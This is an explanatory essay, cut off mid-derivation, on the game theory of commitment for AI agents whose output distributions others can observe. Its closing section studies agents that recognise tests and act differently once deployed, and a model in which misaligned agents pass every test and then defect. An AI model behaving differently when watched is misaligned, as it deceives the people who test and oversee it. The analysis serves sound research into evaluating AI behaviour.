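# Strategic commitment by AI agents whose output distributions others can observe

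## What it means to observe an AI agent's output distribution

An AI agent that acts partly at random has an output distribution, which is the probability of each action it could take in a given situation. Other parties can sometimes learn these probabilities. Suppose a supplier uses an agent built on a commercial language model to negotiate prices. A buyer who expects to face that agent tests the same model with the same kind of offer a thousand times, and the model concedes on price in 300 of those trials. The buyer now has a good idea of how often the agent concedes but doesn't know whether it will in the coming negotiation.

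Human negotiators have reputations too, but unlike AI agents, they cannot be rerun repeatedly from the same starting point. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) start from this difference in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. Source code determines what an AI agent does, so another party can sometimes predict the agent by reading the code or running a copy. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) points out that experience against one agent could also help an opponent against others that run on the same model under comparable prompts.

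The supplier may benefit from this, because a bargainer known to refuse 70% of low offers may attract better ones, provided the buyer has reason to think it will keep refusing at that rate. Working out whether the supplier or the buyer gains takes some game theory.

### Strategies, responses and commitment

An action is something an agent can do in a situation, such as accepting an offer, and the realised action is the one it takes on a particular occasion. Game theorists call a probability distribution over actions a mixed strategy. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts all the probability on one action. An agent's output distribution in a single situation is therefore a mixed strategy, even if nobody chose it with an opponent in mind. A policy is a rule that gives an output distribution for every situation the agent may face.

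Each combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by switching alone.

Timing also matters. In a leadership game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees the commitment before responding. A player commits by becoming bound to a strategy before the counterpart moves, with no way to change it afterwards. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, requires the commitment to be absolute and the follower to see it before moving. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also count a course of action as a commitment if abandoning it is possible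 but carries a penalty. They call a commitment credible when other actors believe that the committed party will follow through. Because such beliefs can be wrong, a safer definition also requires the counterpart to have good reason for the belief.

Conitzer illustrates this with a game simple enough to solve by inspection. The leader picks U or D, the follower picks L or R, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

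| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The follower does best by playing L against U and R against D. The leader's payoff is 1 higher from U than from D whatever the follower does (1 instead of 0 if the follower plays L, 3 instead of 2 if the follower plays R). It is also 2 higher when the follower plays R instead of L, whichever action the leader takes.

U is a strictly dominant strategy for the leader, meaning that it earns more than D whatever the follower does. If both players move at the same time, the follower can therefore expect U and plays L, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The result, UL, gives each player 1 and is the game's only Nash equilibrium. DR would give the leader 2 and leave the follower's payoff at 1, but the players cannot reach it by talking. If the leader only announces D, it still earns 1 more by playing U, so a follower who sees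 this ignores the announcement and plays L. The leader would do better if it could bind itself to D, and better still if it could bind itself to a suitable mixture of U and D.

Knowing the leader's output distribution lets the follower choose a best response without knowing the leader's next action. If the leader plays D with probability *p*, the follower's expected payoff is *p* from R and 1 − *p* from L. R is the best response when *p* is above one half, L is the best response when it is below, and the two are equally good at exactly one half. The follower therefore only needs to know which side of one half *p* is on.

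### Four things a counterpart might see

"Observing an agent" can mean four strategically very different things: seeing its realised action, its output distribution in one situation, its overall distribution across many situations, or the program that produces all of these.

Rock-paper-scissors clearly shows the difference between knowing an agent's distribution and knowing its realised action. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a robot that uses an internal random number generator to play each move with probability 1/3. Learning this distribution doesn't help an opponent, since every reply wins, loses and draws equally often, but an opponent who learns the robot's next move wins every time. The difference is smaller in the example game, where, against a leader who plays D 30% of the time, a follower who knows only the distribution plays L and earns 0.7 on average, while one who sees the realised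 action first always matches it and earns 1.

It also matters where the randomness occurs. Suppose the robot's owner picks at random among three robots, one that can only play rock, one only paper and one only scissors. Over many rounds, the moves look like those of the randomising robot. But an opponent who inspects the robot that the owner sends in will learn its exact move, because the random draw has already happened. Randomness hides an agent's next action only if the draw comes after the counterpart has looked, or from a source that the counterpart cannot predict.

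The overall distribution shows how often each action occurs across all situations, but not which situation produced which action. It can look nothing like the agent's behaviour in any one situation. Foster had language models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the version whose payoffs favoured neither action, Google's Gemma 4 31B, when allowed to reason, picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. Half the prompts listed one action first and half the other, so the totals looked like those of a fair coin, even though an observer who knew the order in each prompt could have predicted every move.

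The program is the most informative of the four. For a language-model agent, it consists of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the instructions and tools its operator has added, and the settings for random choice. Anyone who has all of this can work out, or at least estimate, the output distribution in any situation, including ones that have never come up. If they also know how often each situation arises, they can derive the overall distribution. An observer cannot recover the separate distributions from the overall one, or the program from the separate distributions. Even with the program, a counterpart cannot be sure which action the agent will take if the random numbers come from a source the counterpart cannot see. If the counterpart has those numbers too, it can run an exact copy of the agent, which would make the same move as the original.

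### Where a language model's distribution comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random. A setting called temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

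*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

Suppose a model must answer with a single token and, at temperature 1, gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "accept" rises to about 0.69, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.55. At temperature 0 the software always chooses the most likely token, so the agent plays a pure strategy. Operators can also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which gives the rest zero probability.

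An output distribution depends on the model, its settings and its prompt, and small changes to the prompt can matter a good deal. When Foster asked Qwen3.8 27B for immediate answers in matching pennies, the model chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F, even though the payoffs were identical. For a model like this, the "situation" that determines the output distribution is the whole text it is given, including details a game theorist would consider irrelevant.

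### How outsiders can learn it

Repeated querying needs nothing from the agent's owner except access to the model. Under ordinary sampling theory, *n* independent queries with a true probability *p* give a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a probability of one half, Foster gives a margin of nine percentage points for 120 replies and 4.5 for 480. The buyer who saw 300 concessions in 1,000 trials can put the rate between roughly 27% and 33%. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. Because queries cost money, Foster collected only a quarter as many replies from commercial models as from those that ran on local hardware.

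The formula covers only chance error. The buyer has queried the model, but the supplier's agent runs that model with private instructions, perhaps including a lowest acceptable price. If the buyer's trial prompts differ from the real ones, even a million queries will give a precise estimate of a distribution other than the agent's.

Along with the text, some providers return the most likely tokens at each position and their log probabilities, and Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for programming interfaces to language models, has a field for them. If the model answers immediately, a single query can then replace many. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes such token probabilities as a potentially good approximation of how often each answer would appear if one sent the same query many times. It also warns that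 the first token may belong to a preliminary remark instead of the answer.

This route is now largely closed for the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason before answering. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) likewise list models whose reasoning users cannot switch off, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if they set a temperature. These restrictions do help the buyer in one way. If nobody outside the provider can change the temperature, the supplier cannot have picked an unusual one, so the trials and the real negotiation at least share that setting.

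Open weights let an outsider observe much more. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, choose the settings, read every token probability and run as many copies as their budget allows. If the agent's operator also discloses the prompt and settings, the outsider comes close to seeing the program. Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to use such access. One is to read an agent's code, though they note that this has yet to find practical applications. The other is to run the agent many times on different inputs before dealing with it.

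The oldest way to observe an agent's output distribution is through a record of its past play, which works even when the counterpart has no access to the model. Monitoring and reputation systems can supply such a record for AI agents, as they do for sellers in online marketplaces. However, the record shows only what the agent did in the situations that arose. If it leaves out the circumstances of each decision, it shows only the overall distribution, and if the operator has since changed the model or the prompt, it describes the earlier version of the agent.

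### Models that reason before they answer

Most capable agents now write out a long chain of reasoning before they act, and this breaks the simple link between token probabilities and actions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, give the relation. Write *x* for the prompt, *z* for a chain of reasoning and *y* for the final answer. The probability of the answer is

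P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z π(*z* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where π stands for the probabilities that the model assigns directly. In words: take every chain of reasoning the model might write, find how likely the answer is after that chain, and average, weighting each chain by its own probability. The number of possible chains is astronomical, so nobody can compute the sum. Nor can one skip the reasoning and read off the probability of an immediate answer, because that is a different quantity.

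The supplier's agent might favour a concession in 30% of its chains of reasoning and a refusal in the other 70%, then follow its own conclusion 99% of the time. The chance of a concession would be 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 30%. But somebody who reads the token probabilities at the end of a single run will see a chance of either 99% or 1%, because almost all of the randomness is in the reasoning that precedes the answer.

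Real models behave somewhat like this. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid, with four possible moves at each step. They cut its reasoning short at many points and forced a choice. Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a blind guess. Over the last quarter, it averaged 0.92. In between, the favoured move changed six times on average before it settled. An observer can therefore get quite different probabilities for the same decision, depending on when they look.

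The probability of the first token isn't a reliable guide to an agent's decision either. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995. Forcing the model to open with other tokens left the share of correct final answers on a set of school mathematics problems nearly unchanged. Correctness isn't quite the same as the choice of an action, but the result suggests that a near-certain first token need not mean a near-certain decision.

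A single run of a model gives only one answer, so an observer estimates the output distribution by letting the model finish many times and counting the answers. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb et al., 2026) defines the probability of each final answer at any point in a chain of reasoning, averaged over all the ways the reasoning might continue, and estimates it by sampling independent continuations from that point. Before the first word of reasoning, these probabilities are the output distribution. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) also relies on resampling. One of its experiments had Qwen3-8B decide whether to invite job candidates to an interview and ran each prompt 100 times. On the eight prompts kept because the answers varied, the model said yes 46.3% of the time on average.

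Estimating an agent's behavior by counting its actions is least reliable for rare actions, which may matter most in a negotiation. If an agent walks out of one negotiation in a thousand on average, a buyer who runs a thousand trials has a 37% chance of never seeing it walk out.

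## What a leader gains by committing to a distribution

To see how much a leader could gain by committing, suppose that the follower knows the leader's output distribution exactly and that the leader cannot change it. Real agents seldom fully meet either condition, but this is the case game theory can solve completely.

### The example game, solved

In the example game, let *q* be the probability that the leader plays D. Without commitment, each player earns 1, but a leader that commits to always playing D (*q* = 1) earns 2.

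That is more D than the leader needs. Since D always pays it 1 less than U, it should play D only just often enough to keep the follower on R, which means with *q* just above one half. Against R, the leader's expected payoff is

3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*,

which grows as *q* falls towards one half. Conitzer takes *q* = 0.51, which earns the leader 2.49. At 0.501 the leader earns 2.499, and the limit is 2.5. If *q* drops below one half, the follower switches to L and the leader gets only 1 − *q*. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent. For the moment, assume that it then chooses R, so that the leader gets the full 2.5.

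The follower earns *q* when it answers R, so it does worse as the leader does better.

| Leader's strategy | Follower's answer | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, without commitment | L | 1 | 1 |
| D for certain | R | 2 | 1 |
| D with probability 0.51 | R | 2.49 | 0.51 |
| D with probability 0.5 | R (tie) | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Getting the follower to play R raises the total payoff from 2 to 3. The total stays at 3 as long as the follower plays R, so moving from pure D to the half-and-half mixture just transfers half a unit from the follower to the leader. That mixture is the worst distribution for the follower, which can always earn the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, an amount that is smallest when *q* is 1/2. The follower would do better if everyone knew that it could not see the leader's distribution, because the players would then return to UL and it would earn 1.

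A leader's commitment sometimes hurts the follower, but it can also help both players. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) analyses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two travellers each claim a sum for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but whoever claimed less also gets a small bonus, and the other pays a small penalty. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim the minimum. If one traveller can commit to a suitable mixture of claims, both earn the same amount, close to the best outcome available to the pair.

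The leader gains only if its distribution is a good one to commit to, and a language model's may not be. An agent that happens to play D 30% of the time earns 0.7, which is less than it would earn by always playing U. Showing the follower this distribution doesn't help, because the follower still plays L.

### Why the follower must not see the draw

Committing to a half-and-half distribution is different from tossing a coin to decide which action to commit to. With the coin toss, as with the three robots that could each play only one move, the random draw happens before the follower responds, so the follower sees the result. Half the time it sees U and plays L, which gives the leader 1, and half the time it sees D and plays R, which gives the leader 2. The leader therefore averages 1.5, instead of the 2.5 it gets by committing to the distribution. Even a biased coin can't raise that average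 above 2, which the leader can get by committing to D every time.

The supplier from the negotiation example would make the same mistake if it picked at random each morning between a prompt that makes its agent concede and one that makes it refuse. A buyer who can test that day's agent faces a pure strategy and responds to it. The same happens if the buyer can read the agent's reasoning before responding, since the reasoning largely determines the action.

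### Computing the optimal commitment

In larger games the best distribution is harder to spot. Conitzer describes a method that he and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006. For each possible response by the follower, it finds the distribution that is best for the leader among those that make that response optimal for the follower. It does this with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

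Write *p*(*s*) for the probability the leader puts on action *s*, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the payoffs of leader and follower. For a chosen response *r*\*, the program is:

maximise Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *u*₁(*s*, *r*\*)

subject to Σₛ *p*(*s*) · [*u*₂(*s*, *r*\*) − *u*₂(*s*, *r*)] ≥ 0 for every response *r*,

with Σₛ *p*(*s*) = 1 and every *p*(*s*) ≥ 0.

The constraints in the second line ensure that the follower has no better response than *r*\*. If no distribution satisfies them, *r*\* is never a best response and the leader can ignore it. The leader solves one program per response and picks the solution with the highest payoff.

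Solving the example game takes two linear programs, one for each follower action. The follower earns *q* from R and 1 − *q* from L. To induce R, the leader maximises 3 − *q* subject to 2*q* − 1 ≥ 0, which gives *q* = 1/2 and a payoff of 2.5. To induce L, the leader maximises 1 − *q* subject to 1 − 2*q* ≥ 0, which gives *q* = 0 and a payoff of 1. The first payoff is higher, so the leader commits to *q* = 1/2.

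Geometrically, the possible values of *q* form a line segment from 0 to 1. The follower's best response is L on the left half and R on the right half. Within each half, the leader's payoff is linear in *q* and so is highest at an endpoint, which means the optimum is at 0, 1/2 or 1. With more actions, the halves become many-sided regions, one for each follower response, and the optimum still lies at a corner of one of them.

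This method is fast, in that its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. Trying distributions one by one would be impractical, because a leader with ten actions has more than four trillion to try, even using only whole percentages. In 2016 Conitzer knew of no comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games.

The best distribution to commit to can be computed quickly only in simple games. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, showed that finding it becomes NP-hard if the leader is unsure which of several types of follower it faces, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. In many such games, even finding a good approximation is intractable. The problem is also NP-hard in most games with several rounds of moves. A negotiating agent usually faces both difficulties,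 since it makes and answers a series of offers and doesn't know its counterpart's limits.

### How commitment compares with equilibrium play

A leader that chooses its distribution well does no worse by committing, at least if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Conitzer argues that if the leader commits to its own strategy from any Nash equilibrium, every action the follower was using is still a best response. If the follower now picks whichever of these actions the leader likes most, the leader earns at least its equilibrium payoff, which was an average over them.

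Some games have ties that the leader cannot influence, so its payoff may fall anywhere in a range. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that commitment is still an advantage in these games, in the sense that the leader's range of payoffs is at least as high as its range in Nash equilibria.

They proved the same for correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player its own action, and neither player can gain by disobeying. The leader's best correlated equilibrium is the distribution that maximises its payoff, subject to constraints that make the follower willing to obey and constraints that make the leader willing to obey. Conitzer points out that removing the leader's constraints gives the problem of optimal commitment. Removing constraints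 can never lower a maximum, so commitment is at least as good for the leader. With two players, there is always an optimal solution in which the follower receives the same instruction every time, so the leader needs no mediator and can commit to a mixed strategy. With three or more players, the leader may do better by sending the followers correlated signals.

In the example game, a mediator could choose UR half the time and DR half the time, and tell each player its own action. The follower would be willing to obey, because when told R it expects 0.5 from either action. The leader would not, because when told D it would rather play U. The only correlated equilibrium is UL. The leader's whole gain from commitment, 1.5, therefore comes from being unable to disobey, and it will be tempted to play U instead of D if it can.

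In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, optimal commitment makes no difference. The follower's best response is the worst one for the leader, so the leader should choose the distribution with the highest worst-case payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the leader would also play this distribution in a Nash equilibrium. A rock-paper-scissors player that commits to an even mixture does as well as it would without committing, but one that commits to rock will lose to paper. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* recounts that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed these games by letting one player choose a mixed strategy first and the other reply knowing that strategy but not the realised action. The second player has the same information as a counterpart that can see an agent's output distribution.

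The same 2016 paper proves that, in games without coincidental ties, a pure optimal commitment and the follower's response to it form a Nash equilibrium. So if commitment earns the leader more than every Nash equilibrium, the optimal commitment must be mixed. In the example game, committing to D earns the leader 2, compared with 1 in the only Nash equilibrium, but D isn't the optimal commitment. The follower responds to D with R, and against R the leader would rather play U. It can therefore move a little probability from D to U and earn more while the follower still plays R. A leader can improve on a pure commitment in this way whenever it would prefer another action against the follower's response. If it wouldn't, neither player wants to switch, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

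Committing to a pure strategy can still be useful in games with several equilibria, because the leader can use it to select the equilibrium it prefers. An agent that always takes its most likely action can commit in this way, but it can't get the extra payoff that comes from mixing.

### The same distribution with a different payoff

People have used these methods most in security. A defender has too few guards to cover all its targets, and an attacker can watch the patrols for weeks, so the defender randomises them. Letchford lists several deployed systems, including one that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007 and one that the US Coast Guard adopted in 2011 for patrols in the port of Boston.

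A defender may not know whether the attacker has been watching. Conitzer reports a relevant theorem from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014). If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller part of that set, then every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender can therefore use the same distribution whether or not the attacker sees it.

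It does not follow that commitment is worthless to the defender. Letchford gives a game with two targets and one guard, in which the attacker earns 1 for hitting an unguarded target and 0 otherwise. With one of the payoffs set to 0.01, it looks like this, with the defender's payoff first:

| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard target 1** | 0.01, 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| **Guard target 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

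In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender guards each target half the time, the attacker goes for target 1 about 98% of the time, and the defender earns about 0.02. If the defender instead commits to guarding target 1 very slightly more than half the time, the attacker switches entirely to target 2, and the defender's payoff rises to almost 0.75. Nearly all of this gain comes from the change in the attacker's response, since the defender's own strategy has hardly changed.

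### How large the gain can be

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures the gain with three ratios. Letchford calculates them for the example game in a thesis that presents the same work. Committing to a pure strategy multiplies the leader's payoff by 2 and committing to a mixed strategy multiplies it by 2.5, so the mixed commitment is worth 1.25 times as much as the pure one.

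None of these ratios has an upper limit, even in games with two actions per player. If the follower's payoffs stay the same as in the example game and the leader's change to 0.01 for UL, 1 for UR, 0 for DL and 0.99 for DR, the leader earns 0.01 without commitment and 0.99 by committing to D, which is 99 times as much. If the leader's payoff for DR then falls to 0.02, committing to D earns only 0.02, while committing to a mixture close to half and half earns almost 0.51. Making the small payoffs even smaller makes the ratios arbitrarily large.

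Ratios exaggerate the gain, though. If the leader in the 99-fold case received an extra 10 in every outcome, its choices would be the same but the ratio would fall to about 1.1. The absolute gain is more informative, and it is also large, at 0.98 when the leader's best and worst outcomes differ by only 1.

Other kinds of game do limit how much a leader can gain by committing. Letchford considers drivers who choose routes through a network in which the cost of using a road rises in proportion to the number of drivers on it. With *n* drivers, commitment can cut the leader's cost by at most a factor of *n*. No commitment can bring the leader's cost below that of its best route when it is alone on the network. Even if all the other drivers took that route too, its cost would be at most *n* times this minimum. For every *n* there are networks where the saving comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

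### When the follower is indifferent

The leader's payoff of 2.5 in the example game depends on how the follower breaks a tie. At *q* = 1/2, the follower earns 0.5 from either answer. If it answers L, the leader gets only 0.5, which is half its Nash equilibrium payoff.

Game theorists usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The usual defence is that the leader can avoid the tie. In the example game, it can play D with probability 0.501, so that the follower strictly prefers R and the leader earns 2.499. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in generic games, a leader facing the least helpful tie-breaking can get as close as it likes to the payoff it would earn with the most helpful. Generic games are all games except those that depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Against an unhelpful follower in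 the example game, the leader can never reach 2.5 itself, because it can always improve on a *q* above one half by moving closer to one half.

In games that do depend on coincidences, the leader may have no way to avoid the tie. If the follower always earned the same from L and R, for instance, no distribution would make it prefer R. People can create such coincidences without meaning to. An operator might tell a purchasing agent to accept any deal worth at least 1, so that it treats all acceptable outcomes as equally good. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, study followers of this kind. One of their games, with numbers filled in, is:

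| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Against an ordinary follower, the leader can earn up to 2.5 by playing each row half the time. A follower that only wants a payoff of at least 1 always gets it from L, but might miss it with R if there is any chance that the leader plays Top. It therefore chooses L unless the leader commits to always playing Bottom. In that case it is indifferent between L and R, and the leader earns 2 if it chooses R and 1 if it chooses L.

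In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski and colleagues call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader worse off. Their main theorem is that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single optimal commitment, and that commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and only the leader's are random, a mixed optimum is still unstable, but a pure one may be unstable too.

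The proof uses the regions described above, one for each response of the follower. Suppose the optimal commitment is mixed and the follower has only one best response to it. The leader could then shift its probabilities slightly in either of two opposite directions without changing that response. Because the leader's payoff is linear within a region, either one of the shifts would raise it or both would leave it unchanged. Neither outcome is possible if the optimum is unique, so a unique mixed optimum must lie on a border between regions, where the follower has at least two best responses. The optimum could be stable only if these responses gave the leader exactly the same payoff. The regions have finitely many corners, and with randomly drawn payoffs the probability of such a tie at any of them is zero.

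Bulinski and colleagues illustrate this with the same follower payoffs as in the example game. Call the leader's payoffs *a* for UL, *b* for UR, *c* for DL and *d* for DR. The optimum is U, D or an even mixture, and an optimal even mixture is stable only if *a* − *b* + *c* − *d* = 0. In the example game this sum is 1 − 3 + 0 − 2 = −4. Half its absolute value is the leader's loss of 2 when its payoff drops from 2.5 to 0.5. Mixed optima are common in games like this. If one draws *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the even mixture is optimal with probability 19/48, or about 40%.

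The potential loss is usually not trivial either. If the leader's payoffs are uniformly distributed between −*W* and *W*, Bulinski and colleagues show that the probability of a mixed optimum with a loss of at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/*W*. In their proof, however, the constant can grow quickly with the number of actions, so the bound is weak for large games unless Δ is tiny.

By the earlier result, a pure optimal commitment already belongs to a Nash equilibrium. Together with the theorem, this implies that in a generic game, if a leader can earn more by committing than in any Nash equilibrium, its optimal commitment must be mixed, and that commitment is unstable and leaves the follower indifferent.

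This doesn't contradict von Stengel and Zamir. Their result is about the payoffs a leader can approach, while Bulinski and colleagues are concerned with what happens at the commitment that attains the highest one. A leader can stay slightly away from the tie and lose very little, provided the follower always chooses its best response. But close to the tie, the follower gives up very little by choosing the other one:

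| Probability of D | Follower's loss from answering L | Leader earns if R | Leader earns if L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At *q* = 0.51, a careless follower can lower the leader's payoff by 2 through a mistake that lowers its own by only 0.02. A follower that resents the split can deliberately do the same to punish the leader.

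The leader can guard against this by staying further from the tie. If the follower might choose any response whose payoff is within δ of its best, the leader needs 2*q* − 1 to be more than δ. It therefore sets *q* just over (1 + δ)/2 and gets a payoff just under 2.5 − δ/2. In this game, guarding against mistakes that lose the follower up to 0.2 lowers the leader's payoff by only about 0.1. The leader needs a wider margin if the follower has to estimate *q* from a sample.

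The leader could also pay the follower to break the tie. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders that commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. In the example game, a leader that plays D half the time could promise the follower 0.2 for answering R. The follower would then prefer R by 0.2, the same margin as at *q* = 0.6, but the leader would get 2.3 instead of 2.4. The leader loses less here by playing D more often because raising the probability of D both makes R more attractive to the follower and makes L less attractive.

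## Why a visible distribution is not yet a binding one

The gains from commitment depend on the leader being unable to change its distribution. A buyer who has tried a supplier's agent a thousand times has seen a distribution but has no assurance that it will stay the same. To treat it as a commitment, the buyer needs four premises:

1. The buyer knows the agent's output distribution.
2. The agent will have the same distribution in the real negotiation.
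3. The supplier will draw the action honestly from that distribution.
4. The supplier will carry out whatever action comes up.

If all four premises hold, the buyer should choose its best response to the distribution it measured. The trials support only the first premise, and only up to sampling error. The other three concern what the supplier does after the buyer stops observing it, when the supplier may profit by violating them.

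### How a single redraw undoes the commitment

In the example game, the leader's optimal commitment is to play D half the time, and the follower responds with R. Once the follower has chosen R, the leader earns 3 from U and only 2 from D. Suppose the leader draws its action in private and, whenever D comes up, draws once more and keeps the second result. It then plays D only if both draws give D, so the probability of D falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The leader's expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and the follower's falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Against this distribution, the follower would have earned 0.75 by playing L.

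If the follower foresees the redraw, it will play L, and the leader will get 0.75, less than the 1 it earns without commitment. If the leader can redraw as often as it likes, it can always get U. The follower expects this and plays L, so the outcome is again UL. The leader would be better off if the follower could see that it was unable to redraw.

A redraw does no harm if the follower knows about it. A leader that always redraws exactly once could use an agent that plays D 71% of the time. Two draws in a row would both give D about half the time, so R would still be a best response. But the follower cannot see how many times the leader draws, so it has to guess. If the visible probability of D is 0.51, the follower should switch to L if it thinks the chance that the leader will redraw once is above 4%. If the visible probability is 0.6, it should switch only if it thinks that chance is above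 about 42%.

If the leader plays D with probability 1, redrawing changes nothing because every draw gives D, and a single U would prove that the leader had broken its commitment. Always playing D earns the leader 2, so only the extra half unit from mixing depends on the follower's trust in the draw.

A single observed action can't prove whether a leader kept a mixed commitment. Suppose an honest leader plays U half the time. A leader that redraws once whenever its first draw isn't U plays it three quarters of the time. A follower that considered the two kinds of leader equally likely should, after seeing U, put the chance that it faces the redrawing one at 60%. To catch that leader four times out of five, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest one, the follower would need about 23 rounds. Even then, a leader that faces many situations may cheat in some and compensate in others, so that its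 overall distribution looks right.

### The model may be bound when its owner is not

A language model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt is in one way more firmly committed than a human negotiator. If it plays D with probability 0.51, it will keep doing so even though U always has a higher payoff, because in an ordinary deployment it cannot change its own weights between the test and the negotiation.

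The payoffs, however, go to the deployer, the person or company that runs the agent. The deployer can swap in a model that always plays U, add a line to the prompt, or discard outputs it dislikes, all without changing the model the follower tested.

People who bargain through human representatives have the same problem. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, provided the other side can see both the instructions and that they are hard to change. Economists call this strategic delegation. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives the example of a company that pays its manager to keep it in the market regardless of profits. A rival then has less reason to start a price war to drive the company out.

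This advantage is in doubt if rivals cannot see the manager's contract. In a 1991 paper, *Game-Playing Agents: Unobservable Contracts as Precommitments*, Michael Katz found that in many games a contract the other side cannot observe has no value as a commitment. In the example game, such a contract is no more effective than an announcement, because the supplier could privately change "play D half the time" to "always play U". The buyer therefore expects U and plays L. A private system prompt is a contract of this kind, even when everybody knows which model it runs on.

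Leskelä points out that delegation helps only if the delegate's incentives are already credible. One remedy is to train an agent for a single bargaining situation while the other side watches the training. But something outside the agent must carry out its decisions, and Leskelä warns that even an agent open to inspection may have set something up in its environment beforehand. In the supplier's case, this could be a few lines of code that intercept every concession before it reaches the buyer.

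A distribution can also change by accident, so a deployer can break a commitment it intends to keep. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic took weeks to discover a bug that had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. It also cites tests of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in how they called tools.

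### When the agent can recognise a test

Even if the deployer changes nothing, the agent might behave differently when it believes someone is testing it. Even a slight ability to tell tests from real negotiations is enough to mislead a follower. Suppose an agent plays D with probability 0.51 unless it recognises a real negotiation, in which case it plays U. If it recognises just 2% of real negotiations, its probability of playing D across all of them drops below one half.

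Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse what a tester can do about this. In their model, a principal decides whether to deploy an AI agent that may be aligned or misaligned. A deployed agent takes either a good or a bad action. The aligned type wants the good one. The misaligned type earns *R* from the bad action and −1 from the good one, and nobody earns anything without deployment. If the agent can tell tests from deployment, both types pass every test and then take the action they prefer once deployed, so the tests don't help the principal tell them apart.

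The remedy is to make the agent unable to tell. The principal runs *N* tests that look exactly like the real task and erases the agent's memory after each one. The agent must then use the same probability γ of the good action every time. If the principal deploys only agents that pass every test, the misaligned type's expected payoff is

γᴺ × [*R*(1 − γ) − γ].

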